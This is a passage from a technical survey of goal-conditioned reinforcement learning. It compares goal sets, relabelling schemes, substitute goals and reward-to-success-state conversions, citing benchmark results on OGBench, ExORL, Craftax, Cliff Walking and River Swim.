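3. Draw a query. The default recipe selects all variables 15% of the time and a random scattering of them another 15%. Otherwise it selects between one and four blocks of neighbouring variables, each covering 15–40% of the list.
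4. Build the masked input and apply the success test to the transition.
5. Update the network with the algorithm's own objective, then repeat.

After training, the user supplies a reference state and a query. A query of all ones sets the full state as the goal, and one with three ones can set the cube's position as the goal.

The success test covers the whole region, so the agent learns the region's value directly and avoids the error of using the best single-state value in its place. But the regions are restricted in form. A query can fix the cube's height and leave its rotation free, but it can't express "in the tray or on the shelf", or "to the left of the cup" when the cup may be anywhere.

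### Results on OGBench

Vélez García and colleagues tested four relabelling schemes: full-state goals, a projection fixed in advance to the variables in the official success test, goal sets with the default queries, and goal sets whose queries select meaningful groups such as "object position" or "robot pose". They trained each scheme with five learning algorithms, five times per combination, keeping network size and settings the same. The table gives the average success, in percent, of three of the schemes on the five tasks, out of eight, that involved moving cubes and other objects.

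| Learning algorithm | Full state | Goal sets (default queries) | Projection fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 10.8 | 38.8 | 45.2 |
| Contrastive learning | 11.2 | 34.0 | 46.6 |
| Implicit value learning | 43.8 | 76.4 | 82.2 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 32.4 | 55.2 | 74.0 |
| Distance learning | 24.4 | 70.6 | 54.8 |
| **Average** | **24.5** | **55.0** | **60.6** |

Goal sets more than doubled the average success rate, and every algorithm improved. The average is close to the fixed projection's largely because of distance learning, a simple algorithm that Vélez García and colleagues built as a diagnostic tool. It is the only one of the five algorithms that did better with goal sets than with the fixed projection. The other four averaged 51.1 with goal sets and 62.0 with the fixed projection, so being able to change the query lowered their average by about 11 points.

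The meaningful queries also averaged 55.0 on these tasks, so knowing what each number in the state represents gave no overall advantage for moving objects.

The two PointMaze tasks served as a control. The state there contains little besides the position the agent has to reach, so ignoring the other variables shouldn't help. Success rates were nearly the same, at 47.2% with full states, 47.5% with goal sets and 47.6% with the fixed projection.

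Goal sets gave less favourable results in AntMaze, even though they should help there, because only the robot's location matters and the state also describes its legs. The fixed projection raised average success from 55% to 80%, but default goal sets lowered it to 50%, with large losses for implicit value learning (from 82% to 54%) and implicit Q-learning (from 61% to 30%). Meaningful queries brought the average up to 68%, which suggests that the default recipe is part of the problem. It selects large blocks of variables, and few of its queries specify the robot's location without also specifying the posture of its legs. The method removes the need to choose one definition of success before training, but the designer still has to choose a distribution of queries, and a poor choice can be worse than using full states.

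### One model under many queries

Vélez García and colleagues tested whether one model can follow different definitions of success, using a single-cube task on which implicit Q-learning already did well under every scheme. They changed only the query between tests. Except in the official task, all goals came from recordings held out of training. They ran each model for 100 episodes per definition and counted an episode as a success if it met the definition at any moment. Yaw is rotation about the vertical axis.

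| What counts as success | Full-state model (%) | Goal-set model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position (official task) | 93 | 100 |
| Cube yaw | 58 | 57 |
| Cube position and yaw | 52 | 29 |
| Position of a cube in the air | 65 | 99 |
| Gripper position | 78 | 98 |
| Gripper position and yaw | 72 | 99 |
| Gripper position, yaw and opening | 59 | 85 |

A model with a fixed projection would have needed retraining for every row after the official task. The goal-set model handled the gripper and the lifted cube far better than the full-state model, without retraining.

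The goal-set model did worse than the full-state model on goals that combine cube position and yaw, succeeding 29% of the time against 52%. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that compound goals may suffer from limited data or from interference between the variables. The scoring also makes the combination harder than either part, because both conditions must hold at once. When yaw is the only goal, a cube that passes through the right yaw on its way somewhere else counts as a success. The way queries are constructed may also contribute. One block can select exactly the gripper's position and yaw, because they are adjacent in the state list. But the cube's position and yaw are separated by four other numbers that describe its rotation, and no combination of blocks selects the position and yaw alone.

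Vélez García and colleagues list several limitations. The method works only where the state is a list of variables that a query can switch on and off. Camera images would need a substitute for these variables, such as learned object descriptions or keypoints. Queries that training rarely covered may fail, and learning many queries at once may reduce performance on each. All the experiments were in simulation.

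In 2020, Zadaianchuk and colleagues had already tried a version of object descriptions for images. Their system splits an image into objects, each with one code for its appearance and another for its position, and practises moving one object at a time. A goal that covers the whole scene would require the agent to learn to move every object at once, which they found difficult even for an agent that received the true object positions. When the user supplies a goal image, the agent works through the objects in the image one by one. This allows single-object goals from pixels, but the user can't freely choose which of an object's variables the goal fixes.

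Xu, Schulter and colleagues (2026) also use masks in *InterPrior*, their work on humanoid robots. Their policy receives future positions of the body and an object, the contacts between them, and a mask marking which parts of this information are present. The same policy can therefore follow a hand position, an object pose, a contact or a combination of these. It learns by imitating an expert policy that receives the complete reference motion, and reinforcement learning then makes it more robust. The variables the user leaves open aren't entirely free, because the rest of the movement should still look natural, whereas goal-set relabelling treats all arm postures as equally good once the cube is in place.

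### Goals as lists of facts

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, describes a state by the facts that hold in it, called atoms, such as "block $a$ is on block $b$". A goal lists the atoms that must be true and leaves everything else free. For example, the goal of building a tower might list $b_1$ on $b_2$, $b_2$ on $b_3$ and $b_3$ on $b_4$. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, December 2025) compares three ways of relabelling failed episodes in this setting.

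- **State relabelling** makes every fact that was true at the end into the new goal, including where all the unrelated blocks stood. This goal can be harder than the original one.
- **Propositional relabelling** keeps the largest part of the original goal that the episode achieved. If only $b_1$ is missing from the tower, the new goal is "$b_2$ on $b_3$ and $b_3$ on $b_4$".
- **Lifted relabelling** replaces the names of the blocks with variables, so that "$b_7$ on $b_9$" counts as a case of "$X$ on $Y$". The variables must stand for different blocks, and facts that were connected in the original goal must stay connected. Two separate pairs of blocks therefore don't count as part of a tower.

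Ståhlberg and Geffner trained on small problems and tested on larger ones. In the block-stacking domain, for example, they trained on up to 14 blocks and tested on 20 to 50. For each domain and method, they trained ten models and kept the one that did best on validation problems. Of 1,500 test problems, state relabelling solved 51.0%, propositional relabelling 82.4% and lifted relabelling 78.6%. LAMA, an established planning program that searches and can backtrack, solved 80.8%. The learned policies took the action with the highest estimated value among those that didn't lead back to a state they had already visited.

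Despite the near tie with LAMA, results differed greatly between domains. In a domain about tightening nuts, LAMA solved none of the 100 problems, while both partial-goal methods solved all of them. In a package-delivery domain, LAMA solved 99 and the learned policies solved at most 12. A truck in that domain must bring several packages to one place, one at a time. Random exploration almost never delivers more than one, so there are almost no trajectories with several deliveries to relabel.

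When relabelling works, the practice goals get harder as training proceeds, without any extra mechanism. Early episodes achieve one or two facts of the original goal and later ones achieve more, so the relabelled goals grow. This requires a goal with more than one fact. In a separate maze test, the goal was a single fact, the agent's location, and the exit was about 65 steps away. Ten runs of propositional relabelling, 120 hours in all, produced no successful trajectories. Lifted relabelling could use whatever location the agent had reached, and with it the agent learned to solve every test maze.

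Partial goals also carry a risk, because reaching part of a goal doesn't show that the rest is still reachable. In one domain the agent makes sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If it uses up the gluten-free ingredients too early, it can no longer feed everyone, but it has fed some of the children, so relabelling records the episode as a success. Ståhlberg and Geffner blame this for unreliable learning in that domain and, to a lesser extent, in the one about nuts, where the high score comes from choosing the best of ten models.

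### Learning hundreds of goals at once

Most relabelling methods assume that a state achieves one particular goal, which makes that goal the obvious new label. In Craftax, the survival game that Matthews and colleagues used in May 2026, a single state can satisfy many of the 512 written goals (136 in a simpler version of the game), such as holding five pieces of wood, owning a stone pickaxe and standing beside a furnace. Matthews and colleagues update the agent on all the goals after every step instead of choosing among them.

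Copying each transition once per goal would be far too slow. Their network takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every combination of goal and action. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$, it reduces the error

$$\big(R_g(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_g(s', a') - Q_g(s, a)\big)^2$$

for all goals $g$ in a single pass. With 512 goals this was only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time, and 264 times faster than making the copies.

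Despite this speed, the network often did worse than ordinary methods when pursuing easy goals. It doesn't receive the commanded goal, so it has to divide its capacity among all 512. Matthews and colleagues therefore trained a second network, which does take the goal as input, on the same experience. In one version the agent acts on a weighted mix of the two networks' values, and in another the all-goals network guides a separate policy. On its own, the goal-input network never learned to collect coal. In the mixed version, the all-goals network learned a crude way of doing it, which produced enough successes for the goal-input network to learn it well.

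With 136 goals, a standard algorithm that learned only from the commanded goal did nearly as well as the combined method. With 512, the all-goals network clearly beat the standard methods, adding relabelling to the standard methods helped little, and the combined method did best by a wide margin. The difference comes at least partly from the number of goals. When Matthews and colleagues ran the full game with random subsets of the goals, the standard algorithm got steadily worse as the number of goals grew, while the all-goals network's performance held steady beyond about 150.

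After a billion steps in the full game, the mixed version made a stone pickaxe in 87% of attempts and collected coal in 57%. It never made an iron pickaxe, and its success rate stayed at zero for most goals deeper in the game.

The approach also needs a finite list of goals, and it treats each goal as a separate item, even when the goals are points on one scale. The same agent held exactly two arrows 81% of the time and exactly four 69% of the time, but one or three only 1% of the time, probably because the game makes arrows in pairs. A goal of "at least one arrow" would have avoided the problem. For wood, success was 90% at 10 to 14 pieces, 7% at 15 to 19 and zero at 20 to 24. Someone who wanted as much wood as possible would have to try different ranges to find the highest one the agent could reach.

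## Using the best known state as the goal

The simplest way to make a goal-conditioned policy maximise a reward is to search the recorded data for the state with the highest reward and set that state as the goal. The result is a substitute goal, because it takes the place of the reward function:

$$g^* = \arg\max_{s \in \mathcal{D}} r(s),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded states. The policy needs no further training, and the user only has to supply rewards for a sample of states. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, use at most 10,000.

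Heading straight for the best known state is optimal if the agent can stay there and no reward or penalty elsewhere justifies a slower route. But the goal reflects only which recorded state scores highest, so two reward functions with the same best recorded state lead to the same behaviour, however much they differ elsewhere.

### A peak the agent cannot hold

Suppose a legged robot gets a reward for the height of its body. At the top of a jump the reward is 10, but the robot needs ten steps to land, crouch and get back to the top, and earns nothing in between. It can also trot round a raised track, where every state is worth 5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, if each behaviour starts with its first reward, the returns are

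$$\text{jumping: } \frac{10}{1 - 0.9^{10}} \approx 15.4, \qquad \text{trotting: } \frac{5}{1 - 0.9} = 50.$$

The substitute goal is the top of the jump, because a reward of 10 is higher than one of 5. A policy that reaches the top as often as physically possible earns less than a third of the reward it could earn on the track. More training would not help, since the policy is already optimal for that goal. Jumping is better only for an extremely impatient agent, with a discount factor below about 0.5.

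Choosing the goal with the highest $r(g)\,V^*_g(s)$ partly fixes this. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the goal-conditioned value $V^*_g(s)$ is the discounted time the agent can spend at $g$. This is 1.54 for the top of the jump and 10 for a spot on the track where the robot can stand still. Multiplying each value by the state's reward gives 15.4 and 50, so the rule picks the track. The rule requires episodes that continue after the robot reaches the goal, because shortest-path values don't depend on whether it can stay there.

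The repair fails if the robot has to keep moving. On a ten-state track, it passes each state once every ten steps, so the product for each is only $5 \times 1.54 = 7.7$. The rule then selects the jump again, because it counts the reward at the goal but not at the other nine states.

### Rewards along the way

Touati and colleagues want agents that can follow commands such as "fetch this object while avoiding that area". A goal state in which the robot holds the object would leave out the instruction to avoid the area. Suppose holding the object is worth 10 per step. The quick route takes two steps and crosses the area after the first, at a penalty of 50, while the safe route takes four steps. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the quick route returns $81 - 45 = 36$ and the safe route returns 65.6. A goal-conditioned policy takes the quick route because it is rewarded only for time at the goal.

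Positive rewards cause the same problem. If the goal is one spot on the raised track, and the only way back to it is around the track, the robot trots in circles and earns a return of 50. If the robot can also hop off the track, where it earns nothing, and land back on the same spot two steps after leaving it, the policy hops because that reaches the goal more often. Its return then falls to 26.3.

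Touati and colleagues claim that a method based on goal states "cannot handle dense rewards", meaning rewards spread over many states. They are right when the robot can hop off and back at every spot, because no goal state earns 50 and the best earns about half of that. Without the hop, any spot on the track is a good goal, although the reward is just as dense. Goal states can therefore handle some dense rewards, but whether they do depends on both the reward function and whether the fastest way to the goal is also the one that earns the most reward.

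Later versions of the claim are more careful. Jeen and colleagues write that goal-conditioned methods have no principled way to condition a policy on a dense reward. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says only that these methods do not reliably generalise to dense rewards that no goal state can express. All three versions use "goal" in the narrow sense of a state.

### Nothing better than the data

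A substitute goal also can't exceed the best result already recorded. In the puck-sliding task, if the longest recorded slide is 60 centimetres, the goal is 60. The policy may reach that distance more quickly or reliably than the recorded attempts did, perhaps by combining parts of several recordings, but a slide of 61 centimetres counts as a miss.

Picking the maximum can also cause the opposite problem. If the 60-centimetre slide depended on a lucky bounce, the robot may seldom be able to repeat it, and a policy aiming for 55 centimetres might produce longer slides on average. The highest score in a large dataset is more likely than a typical score to be partly due to luck.

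### Substitute goals on ExORL

In *Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations*, Park, Kreiman and Levine (2024) tested substitute goals as a baseline for their own method. The baseline, GC-TD3, is a goal-conditioned version of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. They trained it on ExORL data from four exploration algorithms in each of four environments: a two-legged walker, the cheetah, a four-legged robot called Quadruped and a robot arm called Jaco. For each of four tasks per environment, they gave the policy the highest-reward state in the dataset as its goal. Their own Hilbert foundation policies instead receive a direction of movement in a learned space, chosen to fit the task's reward.

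The table gives the average return on the twelve locomotion tasks across the four datasets, with four training runs on each. The maximum return is 1,000.

| Task | Substitute goal (GC-TD3) | Hilbert policies | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker: Stand | 805 | 873 | 92% |
| Walker: Walk | 717 | 866 | 83% |
| Walker: Flip | 403 | 631 | 64% |
| Walker: Run | 238 | 398 | 60% |
| Cheetah: Walk | 594 | 886 | 67% |
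| Cheetah: Walk Backward | 475 | 898 | 53% |
| Cheetah: Run Backward | 104 | 224 | 47% |
| Cheetah: Run | 109 | 283 | 38% |
| Quadruped: Stand | 801 | 741 | 108% |
| Quadruped: Jump | 569 | 537 | 106% |
| Quadruped: Run | 355 | 373 | 95% |
| Quadruped: Walk | 409 | 438 | 93% |

Substitute goals did much worse on every cheetah task and on the walker's Run and Flip. They came close on the walker's Stand, where the robot has to hold a pose, which a state describes well. The gaps were also larger on Run than on Walk, which fits the peak-and-loop example. The fastest recorded moment may be a lurch that the robot can't sustain, whereas the walking tasks give full reward at any speed above a modest threshold.

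On Quadruped the two methods did about equally well, averaging 533 and 522. This only weakly supports substitute goals, because the Quadruped tasks hardly separated good methods from crude ones. Another baseline, which represents the reward using randomly chosen features of the state, averaged 542 on Quadruped but did badly on walker tasks such as Flip, where it averaged 151.

Results also varied widely between datasets. On the cheetah's Walk Backward task, GC-TD3 scored 930 with data from one explorer (APS) and 146 with data from another (RND), while the Hilbert policies scored 985 and 843. The averages in the table therefore depend heavily on which datasets went into them. A score of 930 out of 1,000 on a dense walking reward also rules out the strictest reading of the claim by Touati and colleagues.

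Park and colleagues conclude that their policies capture more diverse behaviour than policies that only reach goals. But the two methods differ in how they learn as well as in the instructions they receive, and the Jaco results show that how they learn affects performance. Jaco's tasks are to reach given places, so a goal state suits them. On these tasks, Park and colleagues also tested a version of their method that, like GC-TD3, took the highest-reward state as its goal. With data from the explorer Proto, this version averaged 61 out of a possible 250 and GC-TD3 averaged 8. With APS data, GC-TD3 was slightly ahead, at 88 against 79. Since both methods chose their goals the same way, the difference on the Proto data must come from how they learned to reach them. Some of the cheetah gap could have the same cause. Poor tuning of the baseline is a less likely cause, because Park and colleagues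 tuned both methods separately for each environment.

Jeen and colleagues provide a useful check, because they used one goal-conditioned learner, GC-IQL, on both real and substitute goals. In a maze, where each task is to reach a corner, they gave it the true goal. On the walker and Quadruped, they gave it the highest-reward state from their labelled sample. They trained on only 100,000 transitions per dataset, and compared GC-IQL with forward-backward representations, a method that takes the reward function itself as its instruction. With data from the explorer DIAYN, the average returns were:

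| Environment | GC-IQL | Forward-backward representations |
|---|---|---|
| Maze (true goal) | 436 | 144 |
| Walker (substitute goal) | 52 | 260 |

GC-IQL was therefore far better when the task was to reach a goal state and far worse when it wasn't. Jeen and colleagues suggest that the highest-reward state is a "poor proxy" for the dense reward. They report that GC-IQL did worse than every zero-shot method on locomotion, but their detailed results include exceptions. With RND data, it beat a zero-shot method based on successor features on all four walker tasks. On Quadruped's Roll task with the same data, it scored 224, against 139 for forward-backward representations.

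### Adding speed and height to the goal

One reply to these results is that the goals were drawn from too small a space. Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2025), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, argue that goals can describe more complex behaviour if the state includes quantities such as velocity and acceleration. In a common benchmark task, the goal for a four-legged "ant" is a position on the ground. An ant sprinting across a spot reaches the same goal as an ant standing on it, so no goal can specify running. If the goal includes forward velocity, running can be specified as moving forward at a speed of 1, which the ant can reach and then maintain. Similarly, height can be used to specify jumping, and rate of rotation to specify flipping. Hindsight relabelling still works, because an ant that only managed a speed of 0.3 has reached the goal of moving at 0.3.

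Enlarging the goal space doesn't always help, though. The ant can't hold a goal that fixes both a position and a nonzero velocity, because a moving ant leaves the position at once. Missing velocities also can't explain the cheetah's poor results on ExORL, because the recorded states there already include them. Those goals may have specified too much. A full state includes the angle of every joint at one instant, and a running robot passes through that pose at most once per stride. A better goal for running would be partially specified, fixing the speed and leaving the pose and position free.

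Wantlin and colleagues tested larger goal spaces as part of a system that imitates an expert from a single demonstration. Before it sees any demonstration, the system trains as follows:

1. It estimates how densely the visited states are spread, and picks the stored state in the sparsest area as the next practice goal.
2. It tries to reach that goal and stores the attempt.
3. It trains a goal-conditioned policy with contrastive learning. A network learns to distinguish states that really followed a given state and action from states that did not, and its scores provide an estimate of how much time the policy will spend at each goal.
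4. It trains a second network to guess, from a trajectory, which goal the policy was pursuing.

At test time, the second network predicts the expert's goal from the demonstration, and the system gives that goal to its own policy. This stage uses no reward function.

The guess must account for how hard each goal is to reach. Wantlin and colleagues give the example of someone who takes a six-hour flight to a three-hour wedding. This person spends twice as long flying as at the wedding, but presumably does not like flying twice as much. They also construct a two-state world in which the demonstrator wants to move from the first state to the second, but each attempt succeeds with probability one half. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the demonstrator spends two thirds of its discounted time in the first state, so choosing the most-visited state as the goal would pick the state it is trying to leave.

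For a demonstration $\tau$, the probability of each goal is

$$p(g \mid \tau) \;\propto\; p(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t, a_t) - \log Z_g\Big),$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of the goal before seeing the demonstration and $r_g$ is the reward for reaching it. The term $Z_g$ is larger for goals whose reward is easy to collect, so a given amount of reward counts as stronger evidence for a hard goal than for an easy one. Computing $Z_g$ directly is difficult. The second network avoids this because it trains on trajectories whose goals the system already knows, so the difficulty of each goal is built into the examples.

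Wantlin and colleagues ran experiments on two tasks, Ant Forward and Ant Jump, whose rewards do not specify a goal state. They first trained expert policies on these rewards with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They expanded the ant's goals to include its three-dimensional position together with its linear velocity, or its angular velocity. They then measured regret, the amount by which the imitator's return falls short of the expert's. Contrastive goal inference had lower regret than imitation based on forward-backward representations, so a single inferred goal can contain enough information to imitate a policy trained on a dense reward.

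The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because Wantlin and colleagues trained each type of policy with a single random seed. They also made the forward-backward method collect its own data, although earlier work usually trained it on an existing dataset, and they acknowledge that a better exploration scheme might improve it. Training with the larger goals took 600 million steps, compared with 30 million for goals that contained only a position on the ground.

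### Where the target value comes from

In these experiments the goal came from an expert that had already optimised the reward using PPO. The Forward task required a minimum speed and the Jump task a given height. The expert had achieved both before imitation began, so its demonstrations supplied attainable values. Without an expert, someone who wants the ant to run as fast as possible still has to decide which speed to request.

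A larger goal space can make a better goal available without making the selection rule choose it. If the jumping robot's goal includes height, the robot can hold the goal "at track height" for the whole episode, for a return of 50. But the highest-reward state in the data is still the top of the jump, so the rule would choose "at jump height" as the substitute goal, for a return of 15.4. An expert that trots round the track would solve the problem, because it has already compared the two behaviours.

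Using the expert's last state as the goal worked well when the expert reached its goal and stayed there, but this isn't a general rule either. Wantlin and colleagues note that it would fail for a jump, since the ant may be back on the ground by the end of the demonstration.

The experimenters also set the ranges of target values by hand, with heights from 0.2 to 2, linear velocities from −1 to 1 in each direction, and angular velocities from −2.5 to 2.5. If the ant could run at a speed of 3, no target in that range would require it to, and a demonstration at a speed of 1 would not show that it could.

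## Turning any reward into the chance of reaching a success state

A substitute goal uses the reward at only one recorded state. A goal can account for every reward if it is an artificial state added to the world. In a 2026 post on ICLR Blogposts, Zheng, Bastankhah, Liu and Eysenbach showed that any discounted reward problem with bounded rewards and an additive objective can be converted into a problem of reaching one such state, with the same optimal policy.

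### The construction

1. Rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, by subtracting the lowest possible reward and dividing by the range.
2. Add a success state $g_+$ and a failure state $g_-$. An agent that enters either one stays there.
3. After each action, let the episode continue as before with probability $\gamma$. Otherwise, send the agent to $g_+$ with probability $r(s,a)$ and to $g_-$ with probability $1 - r(s,a)$, where $r$ is the rescaled reward.
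4. Make $g_+$ the only goal.

To succeed right after its action at step $t$, the agent must first survive $t$ earlier draws, which has probability $\gamma^t$. The episode must then stop, with probability $1-\gamma$, and the last draw must come out as success, with probability $r(s_t, a_t)$. The agent can succeed only once, so the probabilities for different steps add up:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s_t,a_t)] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

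The chance of surviving a step is the same in every state, so runs that survive visit states with the same probabilities as in the original problem. The right-hand side is the normalised return, so the policy with the highest return is also the most likely to succeed.

For the robot that can jump or trot round a raised track, the rewards of 10, 5 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, jumping reaches the success state with probability 0.15 and trotting with probability 0.5, so the robot trots. When the task is to fetch an object while avoiding an area, the safe route succeeds 94% of the time and the quick route 89%. Substitute goals led to the wrong choice in both tasks.

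The equivalence is exact only if the goal-reaching algorithm does not discount the future again. Zheng and colleagues show that an algorithm with its own discount factor $\gamma_{\text{aug}}$ optimises the original return at a discount of $\gamma\,\gamma_{\text{aug}}$. If both factors are 0.99, the effective discount is about 0.98, which roughly halves the agent's planning horizon. The designer can compensate by giving the converted problem a higher probability of continuing.

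Episodes that end on their own need another adjustment, because rescaling adds a constant to every step's reward, which would favour longer episodes. *Reducing Scalar Rewards to Binary Success* (Abraham, 2026), a Stanford course report, uses the same construction and corrects for this. When an episode ends naturally, the agent moves to the success state with the probability that corresponds to a reward of zero. If rewards run from −1 to 1, that probability is one half.

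### Older versions of the idea

Textbooks often turn discounted problems into stochastic shortest path problems by treating the discount as a chance of stopping. IIT Madras' *Chapter 3 Discounted cost MDPs* adds a single zero-cost terminal state, which the agent enters with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step. The agent incurs the cost of step $k$ only if it hasn't yet stopped, which has probability $\gamma^k$, so its expected undiscounted total equals the original discounted cost. Every policy eventually terminates, as the shortest-path framework requires. But the agent still accumulates costs along the way, and because there is only one terminal state, reaching it carries no information.

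Game theorists had already removed the running total by adding a second terminal state. Zwick and Paterson (1996) converted discounted two-player games with deterministic moves into games about reaching one of two terminal states, and used the rescaled payoff to set the probability of each. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, extended the conversion to games with random moves. A Markov decision process is such a game with one player, so the 2026 result is largely a special case of theirs.

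Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, reached the same identity from statistics. They stop the process at a random time and draw a single yes-or-no reward, which is "yes" with probability $(1-\gamma)$ times the policy's value. They then search for the policy that makes "yes" most likely. Zheng and colleagues add the link to goal-conditioned algorithms and test whether those algorithms can solve the converted problem.

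### One success state per reward function

The conversion lets goals express dense rewards, even when "goal" means a state. It also works for directional objectives, since the reward can be the distance moved in each step. For an extremal objective, the designer only needs to set an upper limit on the reward. Suppose the puck-sliding robot's reward is the distance the puck slides, and the limit is 10 metres. Slides of 60 and 80 centimetres then have rescaled rewards of 0.06 and 0.08, so the longer slide is still better. A high limit preserves the ranking but shrinks the differences between rewards.

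The conversion loses the main benefit of goal-conditioned learning, which is that one trained policy serves many objectives. Ordinarily, changing the goal does not change the environment's transition probabilities. Here the reward determines the probability of moving to $g_+$, so a new reward function changes those probabilities, and a policy trained to reach the old success state still optimizes the old reward. The designer could give each reward function its own success state and label, but the policy could handle only the labels it was trained on.

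Hindsight relabelling also helps less. A failed episode never contains $g_+$, and an agent that learns to reach a particular spot on the track instead does not learn how likely it is to reach $g_+$ from there. That probability depends on the reward function, which someone still has to write.

### What a wasted step costs

Even for a single objective, the converted problem can be much harder to learn. Zheng and colleagues tested the conversion on Cliff Walking, a grid of 48 cells in which the agent must walk from a random start to a goal while avoiding a cliff. The reward is 0 at the goal, −1 for a step elsewhere and −100 for stepping onto the cliff. Rescaling turns these rewards into 1, 0.99 and 0.

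With a discount of 0.99, for example, an ordinary step ends the episode with probability 0.01, and an episode that ends this way fails with probability 0.01, so each wasted step lowers the chance of success by about 0.0001. From a start 13 steps away, an agent that goes straight to the goal succeeds with probability 0.9988, and one that takes a route one step longer succeeds with probability 0.9987. An agent that wanders forever without reaching the goal or falling succeeds 99% of the time.

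The agent sees the penalty of −1 at every step in the original problem, but has to infer it from rare failures in the converted one. A dataset of 100,000 ordinary steps would contain about ten failures, spread over 192 combinations of cell and action, so most combinations would show no evidence that steps are penalized.

The cliff's −100 penalty causes most of this difficulty. Without it, rewards of −1 and 0 would become 0 and 1, and a wasted step would lower the chance of success by 0.01, a hundred times as much as it does with the penalty. A single rare, large penalty therefore makes the differences between policies that avoid it harder to detect.

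### Cliff Walking and River Swim

For Cliff Walking, Zheng and colleagues collected 100,000 transitions from the original problem to train ordinary Q-learning, and another 100,000 from the converted problem to train four goal-reaching algorithms. These were goal-conditioned Q-learning with and without hindsight relabelling, contrastive learning, and a method that learns shortest distances obeying the triangle inequality. They trained each method four times, ran each policy 100 times in the original grid, and measured how often it reached the goal.

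Q-learning quickly reached a 100% success rate, and the other methods struggled to match it. Relabelling made little difference. A policy only had to arrive, however long its route, so the difficulty of telling a 13-step route from a 14-step one can't explain the weak results.

The second experiment, on River Swim, gave better results. The agent has to swim right along a chain of states while random transitions interfere. It gets a reward of 1 at the right-hand end and a distracting reward of 0.005 for moving left anywhere else. Zheng and colleagues randomised which action meant "right" in each state, let the agents collect their own data and ran each method five times. On short rivers with short horizons, Q-learning on the original problem learned faster and did better than goal-conditioned Q-learning on the converted one. On longer rivers with longer horizons, the goal-conditioned version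 did as well or better.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this to better exploration over long horizons. The distraction may also matter, because an ordinary Q-learner gets 0.005 every time it moves left, which can teach it to stay near the start. In the converted problem, again at a discount of 0.99, moving left leads to success only once in 20,000 steps, so the agent rarely encounters the small reward. If this explains the result, the noise that hurt on Cliff Walking helped on River Swim by hiding a misleading reward, and it would hurt again wherever small rewards encourage the right behavior. Running River Swim without the distraction would help separate the two explanations. Zheng and colleagues do not regard their experiments as a positive sign for solving reward problems this way in practice.

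### Removing the random endings

The agent doesn't have to learn from random endings, because it knows the reward that sets their probabilities. Abraham trains a network $P$ to predict the chance of success and uses the average over the possible endings as its target:

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,r(s,a) + \gamma\,P(s').$$

This removes the extra noise. It is also the standard equation for learning a value function, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. If the network minimised squared error, as is usual in value learning, the method would be ordinary value learning on a different scale. Abraham instead uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which suits predicting probabilities and has often worked better in large networks.

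Abraham compared the two losses and distributional learning on dense-reward tasks. Distributional learning predicts the whole spread of possible returns by dividing them into bins. Scores on D4RL and ExORL are scaled so that the best run on each task gets 100, and are averaged over four runs per task. MT80, a collection of 80 robot-control tasks, has its own scoring, and each method was run on it only once.

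| Tasks | Squared error | Chance of success | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL (5 tasks) | 72.2 | 74.1 | 80.8 |
| ExORL (3 tasks) | 85.0 | 92.1 | 94.1 |
| MT80 (80 tasks) | 75.8 | 83.4 | 88.0 |

Predicting the chance of success did at least as well as squared error on every collection, though the difference on D4RL is well within the margin of error. Distributional learning scored highest of the three on every collection. It also uses cross-entropy, as predicting the chance of success does, so Abraham concludes that the loss alone probably doesn't explain its advantage.

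These results are much better than those on Cliff Walking, but they are little evidence that goal-reaching algorithms work well, because the method uses the reward at every step and never has to find the success state. On MT80, one network handled all 80 tasks, with a learned code specifying the task. This shows that a single policy can handle many converted rewards if it trains on all of them, but not that it can handle new ones zero-shot.

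### When the objective really is to reach a state

In all these tasks the dense reward defined the objective. Control engineers, by contrast, often want a system to reach a target state and use a dense cost function, typically the squared distance from the target, as a stand-in. In *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) analysed when a goal reward is the better choice for such tasks.

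Write $x_t$ for the difference between the state at step $t$ and the target. The classical approach minimises the discounted sum of $\tfrac12\lVert x_t\rVert^2$. The goal-oriented approach maximises the discounted sum of $\exp(-\tfrac12\lVert x_t\rVert^2)$, which is 1 at the target and close to 0 far away. Lawrence and Mesbah prove that

$$-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tfrac12\lVert x_t\rVert^2\Big] \;\le\; \log\Big((1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t e^{-\frac12\lVert x_t\rVert^2}\Big]\Big).$$

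This is Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the logarithms of some numbers is never more than the logarithm of the numbers' average. The main theorem replaces the exponential with the probability density of landing exactly on the target at the next step. It assumes that this density is bounded, the agent observes the full state, and the discount is below 1.

A low classical cost therefore guarantees a minimum goal score, but a policy with a good goal score can still have a very high classical cost. Suppose one policy stays at distance 2 from the target forever, for an average cost of 2 and a goal score of 0.14. Another spends half its discounted time exactly on target and the other half at distance 10, for an average cost of 25 and a goal score of 0.5. The first policy is better under the classical objective, even though it never reaches the target. This is because squared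 distance penalises long detours heavily, whereas the goal score is nearly the same at distance 5 as at distance 10.

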